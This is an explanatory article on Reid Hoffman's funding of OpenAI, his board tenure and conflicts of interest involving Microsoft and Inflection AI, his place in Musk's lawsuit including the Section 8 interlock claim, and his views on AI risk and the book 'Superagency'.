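# Reid Hoffman on OpenAI's governance and AI risk

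## How did Hoffman help fund and govern OpenAI, and why did that end in 2023?

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn in 2003 and joined the investment firm Greylock in 2009, according to a US Department of Defense biography. He backed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from its founding and sat on its nonprofit board from March 2018 to March 2023.

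OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory co-chaired by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans, benefits all humanity. Under its articles of incorporation, OpenAI "is not organized for the private gain of any person." The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the articles among the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

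Donations did not cover the computing power the founders came to think they needed. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, a commercial arm that could take investors' money while the nonprofit board kept control. Fortune (2019) reported that the first backers could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, with any profit beyond that going to the nonprofit.

The draft terms that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018 advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and specified that directors owed legal duties only to the nonprofit. A director who invested therefore had to put the mission ahead of his own return. That arrangement outlasted Hoffman's time on the board. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation.

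### What Hoffman pledged, gave and invested

OpenAI's launch announcement listed Hoffman among nine funders who had together committed $1 billion, without giving individual amounts. The total was partly for show. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk, in an email that OpenAI later released, wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The pledge therefore shows that Hoffman was willing to lend his name to OpenAI in 2015, but it reveals little about how much he paid.

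Hoffman's money mattered more once Musk's stopped. In September 2017 Musk asked for initial control of a proposed for-profit OpenAI, and the other founders refused. Altman later testified that Musk then cut off his quarterly gifts of $5 million (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In emails released by OpenAI, Musk warned in January 2018 that the laboratory was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He resigned as co-chair the next month.

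Gary Rivlin (2025) writes in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at "something magical"*, from a book on the AI industry, that Altman then called Hoffman in a panic to say that Musk was withdrawing his support. Hoffman committed another $10 million and promised to help find more. Rivlin calls this "investing", but in 2018 there was no capped-profit company to invest in yet, so the money was either a gift or a promise that Hoffman later turned into a stake.

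Altman's testimony suggests that at least part of Hoffman's funding was more likely a gift. The Verge's courtroom post *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports that OpenAI aimed to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million. Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation was among the major donors, though the post doesn't give an amount. Tax records on ProPublica's *Aphorism Foundation* page list Hoffman as the foundation's unpaid president, treasurer and director.

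Altman has given Hoffman great credit for this. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) includes private messages from October 2022 in which Altman wrote that Hoffman "supported us in a moment where no one else would". He called the moment "pretty existential", and he testified that OpenAI had very little cash left. But "no one else" is an exaggeration, because the major donors of 2018 also included Amazon's cloud division, Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, and the Good Ventures Foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. If all of Hoffman's $10 million was a gift made that year, it came to about a fifth of the total. He probably stood out because he agreed early and also took on work, joining the nonprofit board in March 2018, a month after Musk left it.

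Hoffman's actual investment was in the capped-profit company. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an aide who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that the first round would probably be "largely Reid" money, with perhaps some from corporations. In July 2019 Fortune named two of the round's backers, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation. Rivlin adds that Hoffman led the round at Altman's request with "another big check," but does not give the amount. Altman wanted a well-known investor to lead because OpenAI had no business plan or product plan to show. Hoffman told Rivlin the investment was "a bet on them being able to do something magical with AI."

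Khosla also backed OpenAI after Musk left, which makes it harder to see Hoffman as its lone rescuer. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) treats Khosla's investment as the start of venture capital's involvement with the company.

A foundation that Hoffman ran held the stake, so a large profit on OpenAI would have increased what he could give away, not what he could spend on himself. That weakens the suspicion of personal enrichment. He still had a conflict of interest, because he had reason to want the foundation's investment to do well while he sat on a board whose duty was to OpenAI's mission.

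### The Microsoft connection

Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, and Hoffman joined Microsoft's board on 14 March 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *LinkedIn Co-founder Reid Hoffman Just Joined Microsoft's Board*). He was therefore already a Microsoft director when he joined OpenAI's board. By December 2018, Altman was telling Musk about a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, Microsoft's return was capped at 20 times its investment, compared with 100 times for Hoffman's foundation and the other first-round investors.

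In the October 2022 messages, Altman called Hoffman "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done" and said he had been helpful with Microsoft in general. The Information's reporting on the November 2023 crisis supports the general claim. It described Hoffman as an informal emissary between OpenAI and Microsoft at critical moments, though one with limited influence. The credit for the 2019 deal rests on Altman's word, and he did not say how Hoffman had helped. But Altman was writing privately to a colleague who was angry with Hoffman, so he had little reason to exaggerate out of politeness.

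Both sides trusted Hoffman as a go-between partly because he was a director of both, but this also put him in an awkward position. He sat on the board of Microsoft, which was investing, and on the OpenAI board that controlled the company receiving the money. Musk's lawyers list two further Microsoft investments: $2 billion in March 2021, which neither company announced, and $10 billion agreed in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. All three investments fell within the five years in which Hoffman held both seats, and Musk later sued over the overlap.

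### Inflection AI

A different conflict, involving Inflection AI, troubled OpenAI's own leaders. Hoffman founded Inflection, which was legally formed in February 2022, with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and others. Fortune (2023) reported that Greylock incubated the company, so Hoffman's firm had an interest in it from the beginning. A profile of Hoffman on Lessie, apparently copied from his own, lists him as a co-founder and board member of Inflection. The company trained its own large language model, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT, and offered a chatbot called Pi.

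From then until March 2023, about thirteen months, Hoffman was both a director of OpenAI and a founder of a company trying to build the same kind of AI. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who was also on the nonprofit board, testified that the directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, months before the public saw the model in March 2023. A director with a competing company could have learned a good deal from such a demonstration, even if no one intended it.

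By October 2022 the matter had become personal. In the exchange that Heath published, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote of Hoffman that he "felt betrayed by him founding a direct competitor". He seems to have been just as hurt that Hoffman had told him he could not imagine Sutskever finding it objectionable. So Hoffman had not hidden the company from his colleagues, but he had misjudged, or pretended to misjudge, how they would react.

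Altman replied with a list of pros and cons. Among the pros were Hoffman's support after Musk left, his help with Microsoft, and that he was "generally a good board member". Among the cons, Altman wrote that Hoffman was strongly motivated by "collecting" status. He thought Hoffman cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection, and that the appeal of calling himself a co-founder had led him into "an uncareful decision". The verdict was mild. It was also odd for a governance problem, because it focused on what Hoffman felt and barely addressed what he might learn on one board and use on another, though neither man accused him of passing anything on.

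The episode did push OpenAI's leaders towards a rule for outside investors, and for some months they were preparing to ask more of shareholders than they had asked of one of the company's directors. Altman thought OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. Brockman was about to meet Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and planned to ask whether he would buy OpenAI shares on condition that he stay out of rival companies that built large models.

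### Two accounts of the resignation

Hoffman announced in a LinkedIn post on Friday, 3 March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board. He said he was leaving because Greylock was funding companies that built on OpenAI's software. One was Tome, a maker of presentation tools, which Malay Mail (2023) named as a paying customer. In the post, quoted by NECN, Hoffman said he had begun to wonder whether his seat might "look like it's leading to differential economic advancement", meaning that Greylock's companies might seem to get better treatment than others. He wrote that OpenAI's board had avoided conflicts up to then, and that by leaving he could "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues". Fortune noted that the post also mentioned his founding of Inflection, but he based his argument for leaving on Greylock.

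That reason had a real basis. According to a May 2023 profile quoted in The Verge's post *One of the fun things about sitting on 11 boards*, Greylock had backed at least 37 AI companies. Any of them might buy from OpenAI or compete with it, and a price change or early access to a model could help one and hurt another.

A different account appeared eight months later, two days after the nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the situation, that Altman had been adamant in asking Hoffman to leave and that Hoffman was unhappy about it. One of these people said Hoffman had played down his part in Inflection, telling others that the company existed largely to help Suleyman. Hoffman declined to comment through a spokeswoman, and Altman did not respond.

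The two accounts are compatible, since Hoffman could have left because the chief executive insisted and then publicly cited a real conflict. It is still unclear who made the decision and which conflict prompted it. The messages of October 2022, which became public only in January 2026, make Semafor's report more believable because they show that OpenAI's leaders resented Inflection five months before Hoffman left.

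But in those messages Altman defended Hoffman and did not propose removing him. If he was insisting on it by March, something had changed his mind. Perhaps it was the success of ChatGPT, which made every rival chatbot look more serious, though this is a guess. The account of Altman's insistence still rests on anonymous sources, who spoke in a week when many people had an interest in how the board's history was told.

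Semafor's reporter thought Hoffman should have stayed because Inflection's failure would have done little harm to his fortune or reputation, he did not run the company day to day, and he had more experience of management disputes than anyone else on the board. This argument is reasonable about Hoffman's motives but less convincing about the structural worry, because even a well-intentioned director cannot forget one company's plans when he advises another.

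Recusing himself from certain votes would not have solved much either. Nell Minow, a specialist in corporate governance, told Fortune in December 2023, for an article on technology directors with AI interests elsewhere, that "AI issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy". Her point would apply even more to OpenAI, whose only business was AI, than to companies with many lines of business.

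### The test the board set itself

Meanwhile, the board had been deciding which conflicts of interest to accept. Toner testified in a deposition quoted by Heath that the board discussed the question several times between the summer of 2022 and April 2023, because many current and potential members had ties to AI companies. It decided that "the bar for excessive conflict of interest" was close involvement with a company that was training its own highly advanced language models in competition with OpenAI.

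Hoffman failed that test. Inflection trained its own models and competed with ChatGPT, and a co-founder who sits on the board is closely involved on any ordinary reading. He reportedly tended to play down his role, which makes sense because "closely" was the only word in the test he could dispute. In public, he stressed his ties to companies like Tome and mentioned Inflection only in passing. But Tome and similar companies used OpenAI's models and did not train rivals to them, so those ties would not have disqualified him under the board's standard.

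Toner did not name Hoffman in this part of her testimony or say exactly when the board set its rule. The discussions overlapped with his last months as a director, so his case may have helped shape the standard as well as failing to meet it.

The test also matters for one other director, Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, who had joined the board in 2018. Quora sold Poe, a product that gave users access to language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. In April 2023, a month after Hoffman's exit, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down.

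Toner was surprised, because Quora did not train the models it offered and so did not meet the criterion. When she wrote back to say so, Brockman gave another reason, that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director was making communication difficult inside the company. She persuaded Altman to speak to D'Angelo first, and the matter seemed to fade. Later she learned that Altman had either never had that conversation or had not used it to try to solve the problem, and had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing them.

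Toner was a party to the dispute, having voted to dismiss Altman that November, and Altman's actions can be read more kindly. He may have believed that any commercial tie to OpenAI's rivals was too much, in which case he was treating D'Angelo much as he is said to have treated Hoffman. That would be consistent, but Toner says the board had adopted a different rule. This reading also fits poorly with Brockman's change of grounds. Under the rule as Toner described it, Hoffman had to leave and D'Angelo could stay, and that is what happened. Two more directors left after Hoffman in 2023, so the board had six members, including D'Angelo, when the November crisis began.

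Inflection did not last long as a rival. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion from investors including Microsoft and Hoffman. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to run a new AI division, along with nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 staff. *The $650 Million Conflict* (2025), an article on the deal, puts Microsoft's payment at about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection then turned to selling AI software to businesses.

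Hoffman was again on both sides of the deal, as a director of Microsoft, which paid, and as a co-founder of and investor in the company that received the money. He kept his Microsoft seat for more than two years afterwards. GeekWire (2026) reported that on 2 June 2026 he told Microsoft he would not stand for re-election at that year's shareholder meeting. Microsoft said his decision was not due to any disagreement.

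## What part did Hoffman play in the fights over OpenAI after leaving its board?

On Friday 17 November 2023, eight months after Hoffman left, the remaining directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that they had lost confidence in him as chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. Investors and staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace him. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research team of their own, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. He answered to a new interim board of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay.

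The former directors' reasons came out slowly. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes. She added that two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and had provided screenshots as evidence. Sutskever and others had compiled some 70 pages of messages and documents in which they accused Altman of habitual lying, particularly about safety. The new board hired lawyers to investigate, and they concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published no written report of their findings, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion against the 70 pages.

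Two of Toner's complaints involve events from Hoffman's time as a director. OpenAI created the companies behind its startup fund in July 2021 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. If Toner is right, Altman either withheld the same information from Hoffman or told some directors more than others.

Hoffman nevertheless supported Altman in the crisis. As a former director, he had no vote, and The Information's account of him as a go-between with limited influence suggests that he did not decide the outcome. He also had interests in that outcome, which matter to anyone who treats his support as a former director's judgment. He sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, was mediating between Altman and the directors while offering Altman a job. Hoffman's foundation had also invested in the capped-profit company, and the dismissal endangered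 a sale of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. These interests don't prove that he backed Altman for the money. Altman had defended him a year earlier, when Sutskever felt betrayed over Inflection, and Hoffman may simply have thought Altman was the right person for the job.

### Would Hoffman's vote have saved Altman?

At the start of 2023 the nonprofit board had nine members. Hoffman, Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left during the year. The six who remained were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley together had the minimum four votes needed to do this.

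If Hoffman alone had stayed, the four would still have had a majority, because a board of seven also needs four votes. If all three departed directors had stayed, the board would have had nine members and a majority would have required five votes. The four would then have needed the vote of Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd, assuming that neither Altman nor Brockman would have voted for the dismissal. A board of eight also needs five votes, so the threshold fell to four only with the second departure.

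This arithmetic can't show how Hoffman or anyone else would have voted, or whether the four would have acted at all with different colleagues on the board. Hoffman's absence may have mattered more to the discussion than to the vote count. On a board of six or seven, the four needed all their votes for a majority, and within three days Sutskever changed his mind, signed the employees' letter and apologised. If Hoffman had been on the board and had persuaded Sutskever to change his mind a week earlier, there would have been no majority. Semafor's point about Hoffman's experience of management disputes is somewhat persuasive here, but only if Sutskever would have listened to Hoffman while still angry with him.

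### What Musk accused Hoffman of

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August, arguing that Altman had lured him into funding a charity and turned it into a business. On 14 November 2024 his lawyers, Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, filed a *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) that added Hoffman and Microsoft as defendants. Musk's AI company, xAI, joined as a plaintiff, as did Zilis, who like Hoffman was one of the three directors who had left OpenAI's board in 2023.

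The complaint ran to 107 pages and 26 counts, including fraud and racketeering. The lawyers wrote that "the Defendants" had conned Musk and enriched themselves by hundreds of billions of dollars, but their first footnote excluded Hoffman from that term except in Counts XVI and XVII. Count XVI concerned interlocking directorates, in which one person serves as a director or officer of two competing companies, and Count XVII concerned unfair competition under California law. So Musk did not accuse Hoffman of defrauding him, betraying the charity or joining a conspiracy.

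He did not accuse Hoffman of self-dealing either, which is more surprising. One count relied on a California statute about transactions in which a charity's director has a material financial interest, and Hoffman's foundation had invested in the company that his board controlled. Perhaps the lawyers doubted that a charitable foundation's stake counted as Hoffman's own.

Musk and xAI also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, and that this amounted to an illegal boycott. OpenAI's leaders had discussed a rule of this kind in October 2022, when they were upset about Inflection. Altman swore in a declaration that OpenAI had set no such condition. He said that investors who received its confidential information would lose access to it if they made more than passive investments in a rival. OpenAI's lawyers argued that an investor with a serious role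 in both companies could misuse what it learned. That argument is sensible, but it applies at least as strongly to a director who helps found a competitor, as Hoffman had done.

### How Section 8 works, and whether it fits

The interlock claim rested on Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law. The Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it, and their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed in Musk's case on 10 January, sets out its requirements. Because the law is meant to prevent harm, a plaintiff need not show that the shared director passed on secrets or that customers suffered. Holding both board seats is itself the violation if several conditions are met.

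One person must be a director or officer of two corporations at the same time. Hoffman plainly was, from March 2018 to March 2023. (The agencies, repeating the complaint, started the overlap in March 2017, when he had joined only Microsoft's board.)

The two corporations must also be competitors, such that an agreement between them to stop competing would violate the antitrust laws. This is much harder to settle, because Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and supplied its computing power, and OpenAI had little to sell for the first part of Hoffman's tenure. Musk's lawyers made competition even harder to prove by alleging a "de facto merger" and writing that "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft." Lawyers can argue inconsistent theories in the alternative, but if the companies had effectively merged, they were not obviously competitors.

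At the time of the case, Section 8 covered corporations with more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. It exempted an overlap if either company's competing sales were below $4,855,900 or below 2% of its total sales, or if both companies' competing sales were below 4% of their total sales. The 2% exemption looks like a serious obstacle for Musk. Microsoft's revenue in 2022 was roughly $200 billion, so its sales in competition with OpenAI would have had to reach about $4 billion a year before the law applied.

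A director who was eligible when elected also has a one-year grace period if a later change makes the two companies competitors. If OpenAI and Microsoft became competitors only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Hoffman resigned well within that year. If they were already competing over AI models or research in 2020 or 2021, the grace period would not have protected him.

Inflection seemed a better target than Microsoft because it was building the same kind of product as OpenAI, but Section 8 would have exempted it if its sales were below the threshold, and it was only about a year old when Hoffman left OpenAI's board. The worry at OpenAI was about what Inflection might learn and later become, which existing sales don't measure. The board's own test, based on close involvement with a company training rival models, suited that danger better than Section 8 did.

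### Did resigning end the matter?

No judge ruled on any of these points, because the case was decided on timing. Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction to bar interlocks between the two boards and stop either company from benefiting from information obtained through them. The request also covered Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023, just after Altman's return, until July 2024. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was nothing left to stop, since neither she nor Hoffman still had a role on the board.

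The antitrust agencies objected to that defence. They took no position on the facts or on whether Musk should get his injunction, but they urged the court not to hold that a resignation is enough to end a Section 8 claim. Otherwise, they argued, a company could drop an illegal arrangement when challenged and resume it later. They relied on *TRW v. FTC*, a 1981 appeal in which the shared director had resigned, decided not to stand for re-election and sworn to avoid such posts in future. The appeal court still allowed the case to continue. The agencies also argued that sensitive information stays useful after the director who had access to it has left.

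The law firm BCLP described the filing, made in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of "a late push by the government" to widen liability for interlocks. But two Republican FTC commissioners also backed it in the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against Musk on 4 March 2025 in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She distinguished standing, which requires the plaintiff to show that he had a live injury when he sued, from mootness, which concerns whether a case that began properly has since lost its purpose. A defendant who claims mootness carries the heavy burden of showing that the conduct will not recur.

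Musk's lawyers had relied on *TRW* and on the 1953 Supreme Court case *United States v. W. T. Grant*, in which a director resigned just after the government sued. Hoffman had resigned about 20 months before Musk named him, and Templeton four months before. Musk's original federal complaint, filed within a month of her departure, did not mention Section 8. Gonzalez Rogers held that the resignations could not have made a claim moot because no live claim had ever existed. *TRW* was closer to Musk's situation because the director in that case had also left before the formal complaint, but Gonzalez Rogers concluded that later Supreme Court decisions prevented her from following it on standing.

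Musk could still have established standing by showing that a new interlock was imminent. His lawyers submitted articles and interviews in which Hoffman suggested he was unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board, as Semafor had also reported. The judge found that this fell well short of a threat to return. The lawyers also argued that the resignations had come only under suspicion from antitrust regulators, but offered no concrete evidence. The judge denied the injunction and, in a footnote, dismissed the Section 8 count.

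Her reasoning on the resignations is persuasive, since someone can regret losing a board seat without having any prospect of getting it back. She did not address the agencies' other argument, about information that the companies keep after the overlap ends. A precedent she quoted left room for that argument, since past illegal conduct can support an injunction if it has "continuing, present adverse effects". But Musk would have needed evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI still held something useful that it had learned through Hoffman. The ruling therefore meant that Musk had sued too late to get an order against Hoffman's holding both seats, but it did not clear Hoffman of having held them illegally.

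### The claim that remained

The unfair-competition count lasted longer. California courts interpret the state's unfair-competition law partly by reference to the FTC Act, which can cover conduct that violates the spirit of the antitrust laws but not their letter. Hoffman's holding both board seats might therefore count as unfair even if one of Section 8's exemptions protected it.

Gonzalez Rogers had decided to hurry the charity claims to trial and set most of the rest aside. On 4 April 2025, she stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely (Atkins, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, 2025). A week later, Musk argued in a filing that Hoffman and Templeton should remain in the case because the state-law claim was plausible in its own right (MLex, *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'*, 2025). The pair answered on 16 April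 that the judge had already found that no interlock existed when Musk sued (MLex, *Microsoft defendants advocate in US for dismissal from Musk's OpenAI lawsuit*, 2025). Their reply was strong because both counts rested on the same facts.

On 1 May, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) ruled only on the claims she had chosen for the first trial. She closed Hoffman's joint motion with Microsoft and Templeton without deciding the unfair-competition count against him. Three weeks later, Musk's lawyers named Hoffman again in their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), still on only two counts. They again listed the Section 8 claim that the judge had dismissed in March, but this did not revive it.

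The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims beforehand, and Fortune (2026) reported that two of the original 26 claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, were left for the jury. Neither was against Hoffman, but his name came up in Altman's testimony about who had kept OpenAI going after Musk stopped donating.

On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had waited too long to sue. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* that Musk promised to take the case to the region's federal appeals court. An appeal on the charity claims would not directly affect Hoffman. The verdict also does not settle the claim against him,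 because the jury did not consider it. Lateness is a weaker defence for Hoffman than it was for Altman, because Musk sued Hoffman less than two years after the overlap ended.

Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, noted that the trial's three weeks of testimony about fierce rivalry in the AI industry would make the claims that the judge had set aside harder to prove. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that there was "a lot of competition" in the industry. Evidence of competition hurts the boycott claim more than the one against Hoffman, since a law against shared directors applies only if the two companies compete. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust and other remaining claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against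 OpenAI* (2026).

### OpenAI's conversion

The larger issue in the lawsuit was OpenAI's corporate form. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block its planned conversion to a for-profit company. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's emails with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, but she agreed that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion would do irreparable harm. OpenAI completed the conversion that October, before the trial. Musk then asked the court to undo it and to remove Altman from the board, but the verdict left the new structure and Altman's board seat in place.

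Musk's case depended on the idea that early donors had funded a nonprofit and were entitled to have it remain one. Hoffman was an early donor too, but his foundation had also invested in the commercial arm, and he was still a Microsoft director when OpenAI completed its conversion.

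## What did Hoffman say about AI risk up to 2025, and how sound is the case?

Hoffman gave money to limit AI's harms years before he became one of its best-known defenders. On 10 January 2017, he and Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic investment firm, each committed $10 million to a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Hoffman spoke of an "urgency to ensure that AI benefits society and minimizes harm" in Omidyar Network's press release, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). He worried that AI could influence criminal justice, health care and education while the data and code behind its decisions stayed "largely invisible".

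These worries were about harms already under way. The fund's list of possible topics included accountability, fairness and who gets a say in how engineers build AI, but not extinction or loss of control. The first grants came to $7.6 million, and MIT Media Lab's *AI for the public interest fund to explore bias in criminal justice* gives autonomous vehicles and bias in the courts as the main subjects. Hoffman's 2015 pledge to OpenAI, whose purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone, suggests that he also took the longer-term question seriously, though it doesn't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

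### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In late March 2023, a few weeks after Hoffman left OpenAI's board, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter that, according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Hoffman did not sign the letter calling for an AI slowdown. About a week later he told CNBC that the call was a cover for self-interest, according to TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*. That charge was easy to make against Musk, but the letter had many other signatories, and Hoffman had a rival AI company of his own to protect.

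He gave better reasons later. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), recorded on 9 May, he said he had advised the US commerce secretary and the national security adviser that the "slow down" narrative was "actually dangerous". He argued that future AI would bring better safety along with its other benefits, so governments should concentrate on keeping it from bad actors. Prakash (2023), in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development*, reports that Hoffman called a six-month pause "foolish" and "anti-humanist" at the CogX festival in London that September, and accepted the label "accelerationist". He also argued that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer.

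Hoffman's best point at CogX, quoted in City AM's *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as 'anti-humanist'*, was his suggestion that the developers who agreed to stop would be the ones who cared about humanity, which would leave AI development to the rest. That is a real problem for any voluntary moratorium. But he also mocked the idea that a letter could make "every human being" stop, when the letter was addressed to the few laboratories able to train a model beyond GPT-4. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, valued the pause almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent for later cooperation. Even a pause that some laboratories ignored could have served that purpose.

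Hoffman was more cautious about certain kinds of AI than his slogans suggest. In the May interview he called autonomy "one of the lines that we have to cross carefully" and said he also watched self-improving code closely. If someone had released a bot that was changing itself unsupervised, he said, "We should go capture it or kill it today." He expected an early rule requiring that a person own and answer for every AI. He also wanted developers to be liable for harms covered by an agreed set of safety tests, and users to be responsible for the rest. He said he had in mind dangers like hacking and was leaving existential risk aside.

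In the same month, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hoffman's name does not appear among the hundreds of signatories displayed with it. The signatories included Altman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Hoffman's co-founder Suleyman, who was then running Inflection. The statement did not ask for a pause, so Hoffman could have signed it without contradicting himself. His absence sets him apart from most of the people he had worked with on AI, though it doesn't prove that he dismissed the danger.

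His book of that spring, *Impromptu*, written with GPT-4, avoided the question. It showed how people might use AI in fields it was expected to ruin, such as journalism and education. Hoffman later acknowledged, in AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), that the book "didn't really address the concerns as much". He tried to address them in *Superagency*, written with the technology journalist Greg Beato and published in January 2025.

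### The argument of *Superagency*

The title of Hoffman and Beato's *Superagency* refers to what happens when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at the same time. Individuals then benefit from their own new powers "and everyone else's too", they write. Hoffman used cars to explain the idea in a talk on 30 January 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* A car takes its owner further, but it also brings the doctor to a grandparent who is too ill to travel. He thinks most fears about AI, from misinformation to lost jobs, are fears of losing agency, meaning people's ability to make choices and influence their own lives. He argues that people feared the printing press and the car for similar reasons, but that both ended up giving them more agency.

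Hoffman divides opinion about AI into four camps. Doomers see it as an existential threat and want to stop it. Gloomers think it is inevitable but expect it to go badly, with heavy job losses. Zoomers want as much of it as possible, as fast as possible. He calls himself a bloomer, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* describes bloomers as "driving forward while tapping the brakes".

The labels combine how dangerous someone thinks AI is with what they want done about it, which are separate questions. Altman signed the extinction statement and went on building frontier models, so he fits none of the camps well. Someone who expects great benefits from AI but wants a temporary halt to the riskiest training doesn't fit them well either.

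In *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, the introduction to their book, Hoffman and Beato begin the case for the bloomers' approach by arguing that experts and regulators can't design the future in advance, because society discovers it by trying things. They therefore favour iterative deployment, a term they take from OpenAI, meaning that developers release AI to large numbers of people, watch what happens and correct course.

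They think prohibition fails because rival groups and countries want different things, and the more powerful a technology is, the harder it is to get them all to hold back. They think the surest way to prevent a bad future is to build a better one that makes the bad one harder to reach.

Hoffman believes that innovation itself makes AI safer. Besides his claim about larger models, he argues that faster progress would help defenders as well as attackers. For example, an AI on a phone could warn a parent that a call from a child asking for money may be a scam. This argument is plausible for fraud, where both sides get many attempts, but less convincing where one successful attack could do enormous damage, because the defenders would have to succeed every time.

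He also treats delay as a harm. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said he could foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that was better than today's average family doctor and cost less than $5 an hour to run. He said any suffering before it arrives is "all on us" for not having built it sooner.

Hoffman still wants some regulation, though less than many of AI's critics do. He would start with the gravest dangers, such as terrorists, rogue states and criminals who might take down the power grid. He thinks companies should have safety plans and be able to explain what they test for. For lesser harms, he prefers measurement and penalties to detailed rules. If a social network shows a terrorist attack, for example, he thinks its fine should grow with the number of people who see it, and independent auditors should check the count. The company would then have a reason to invent its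 own solution.

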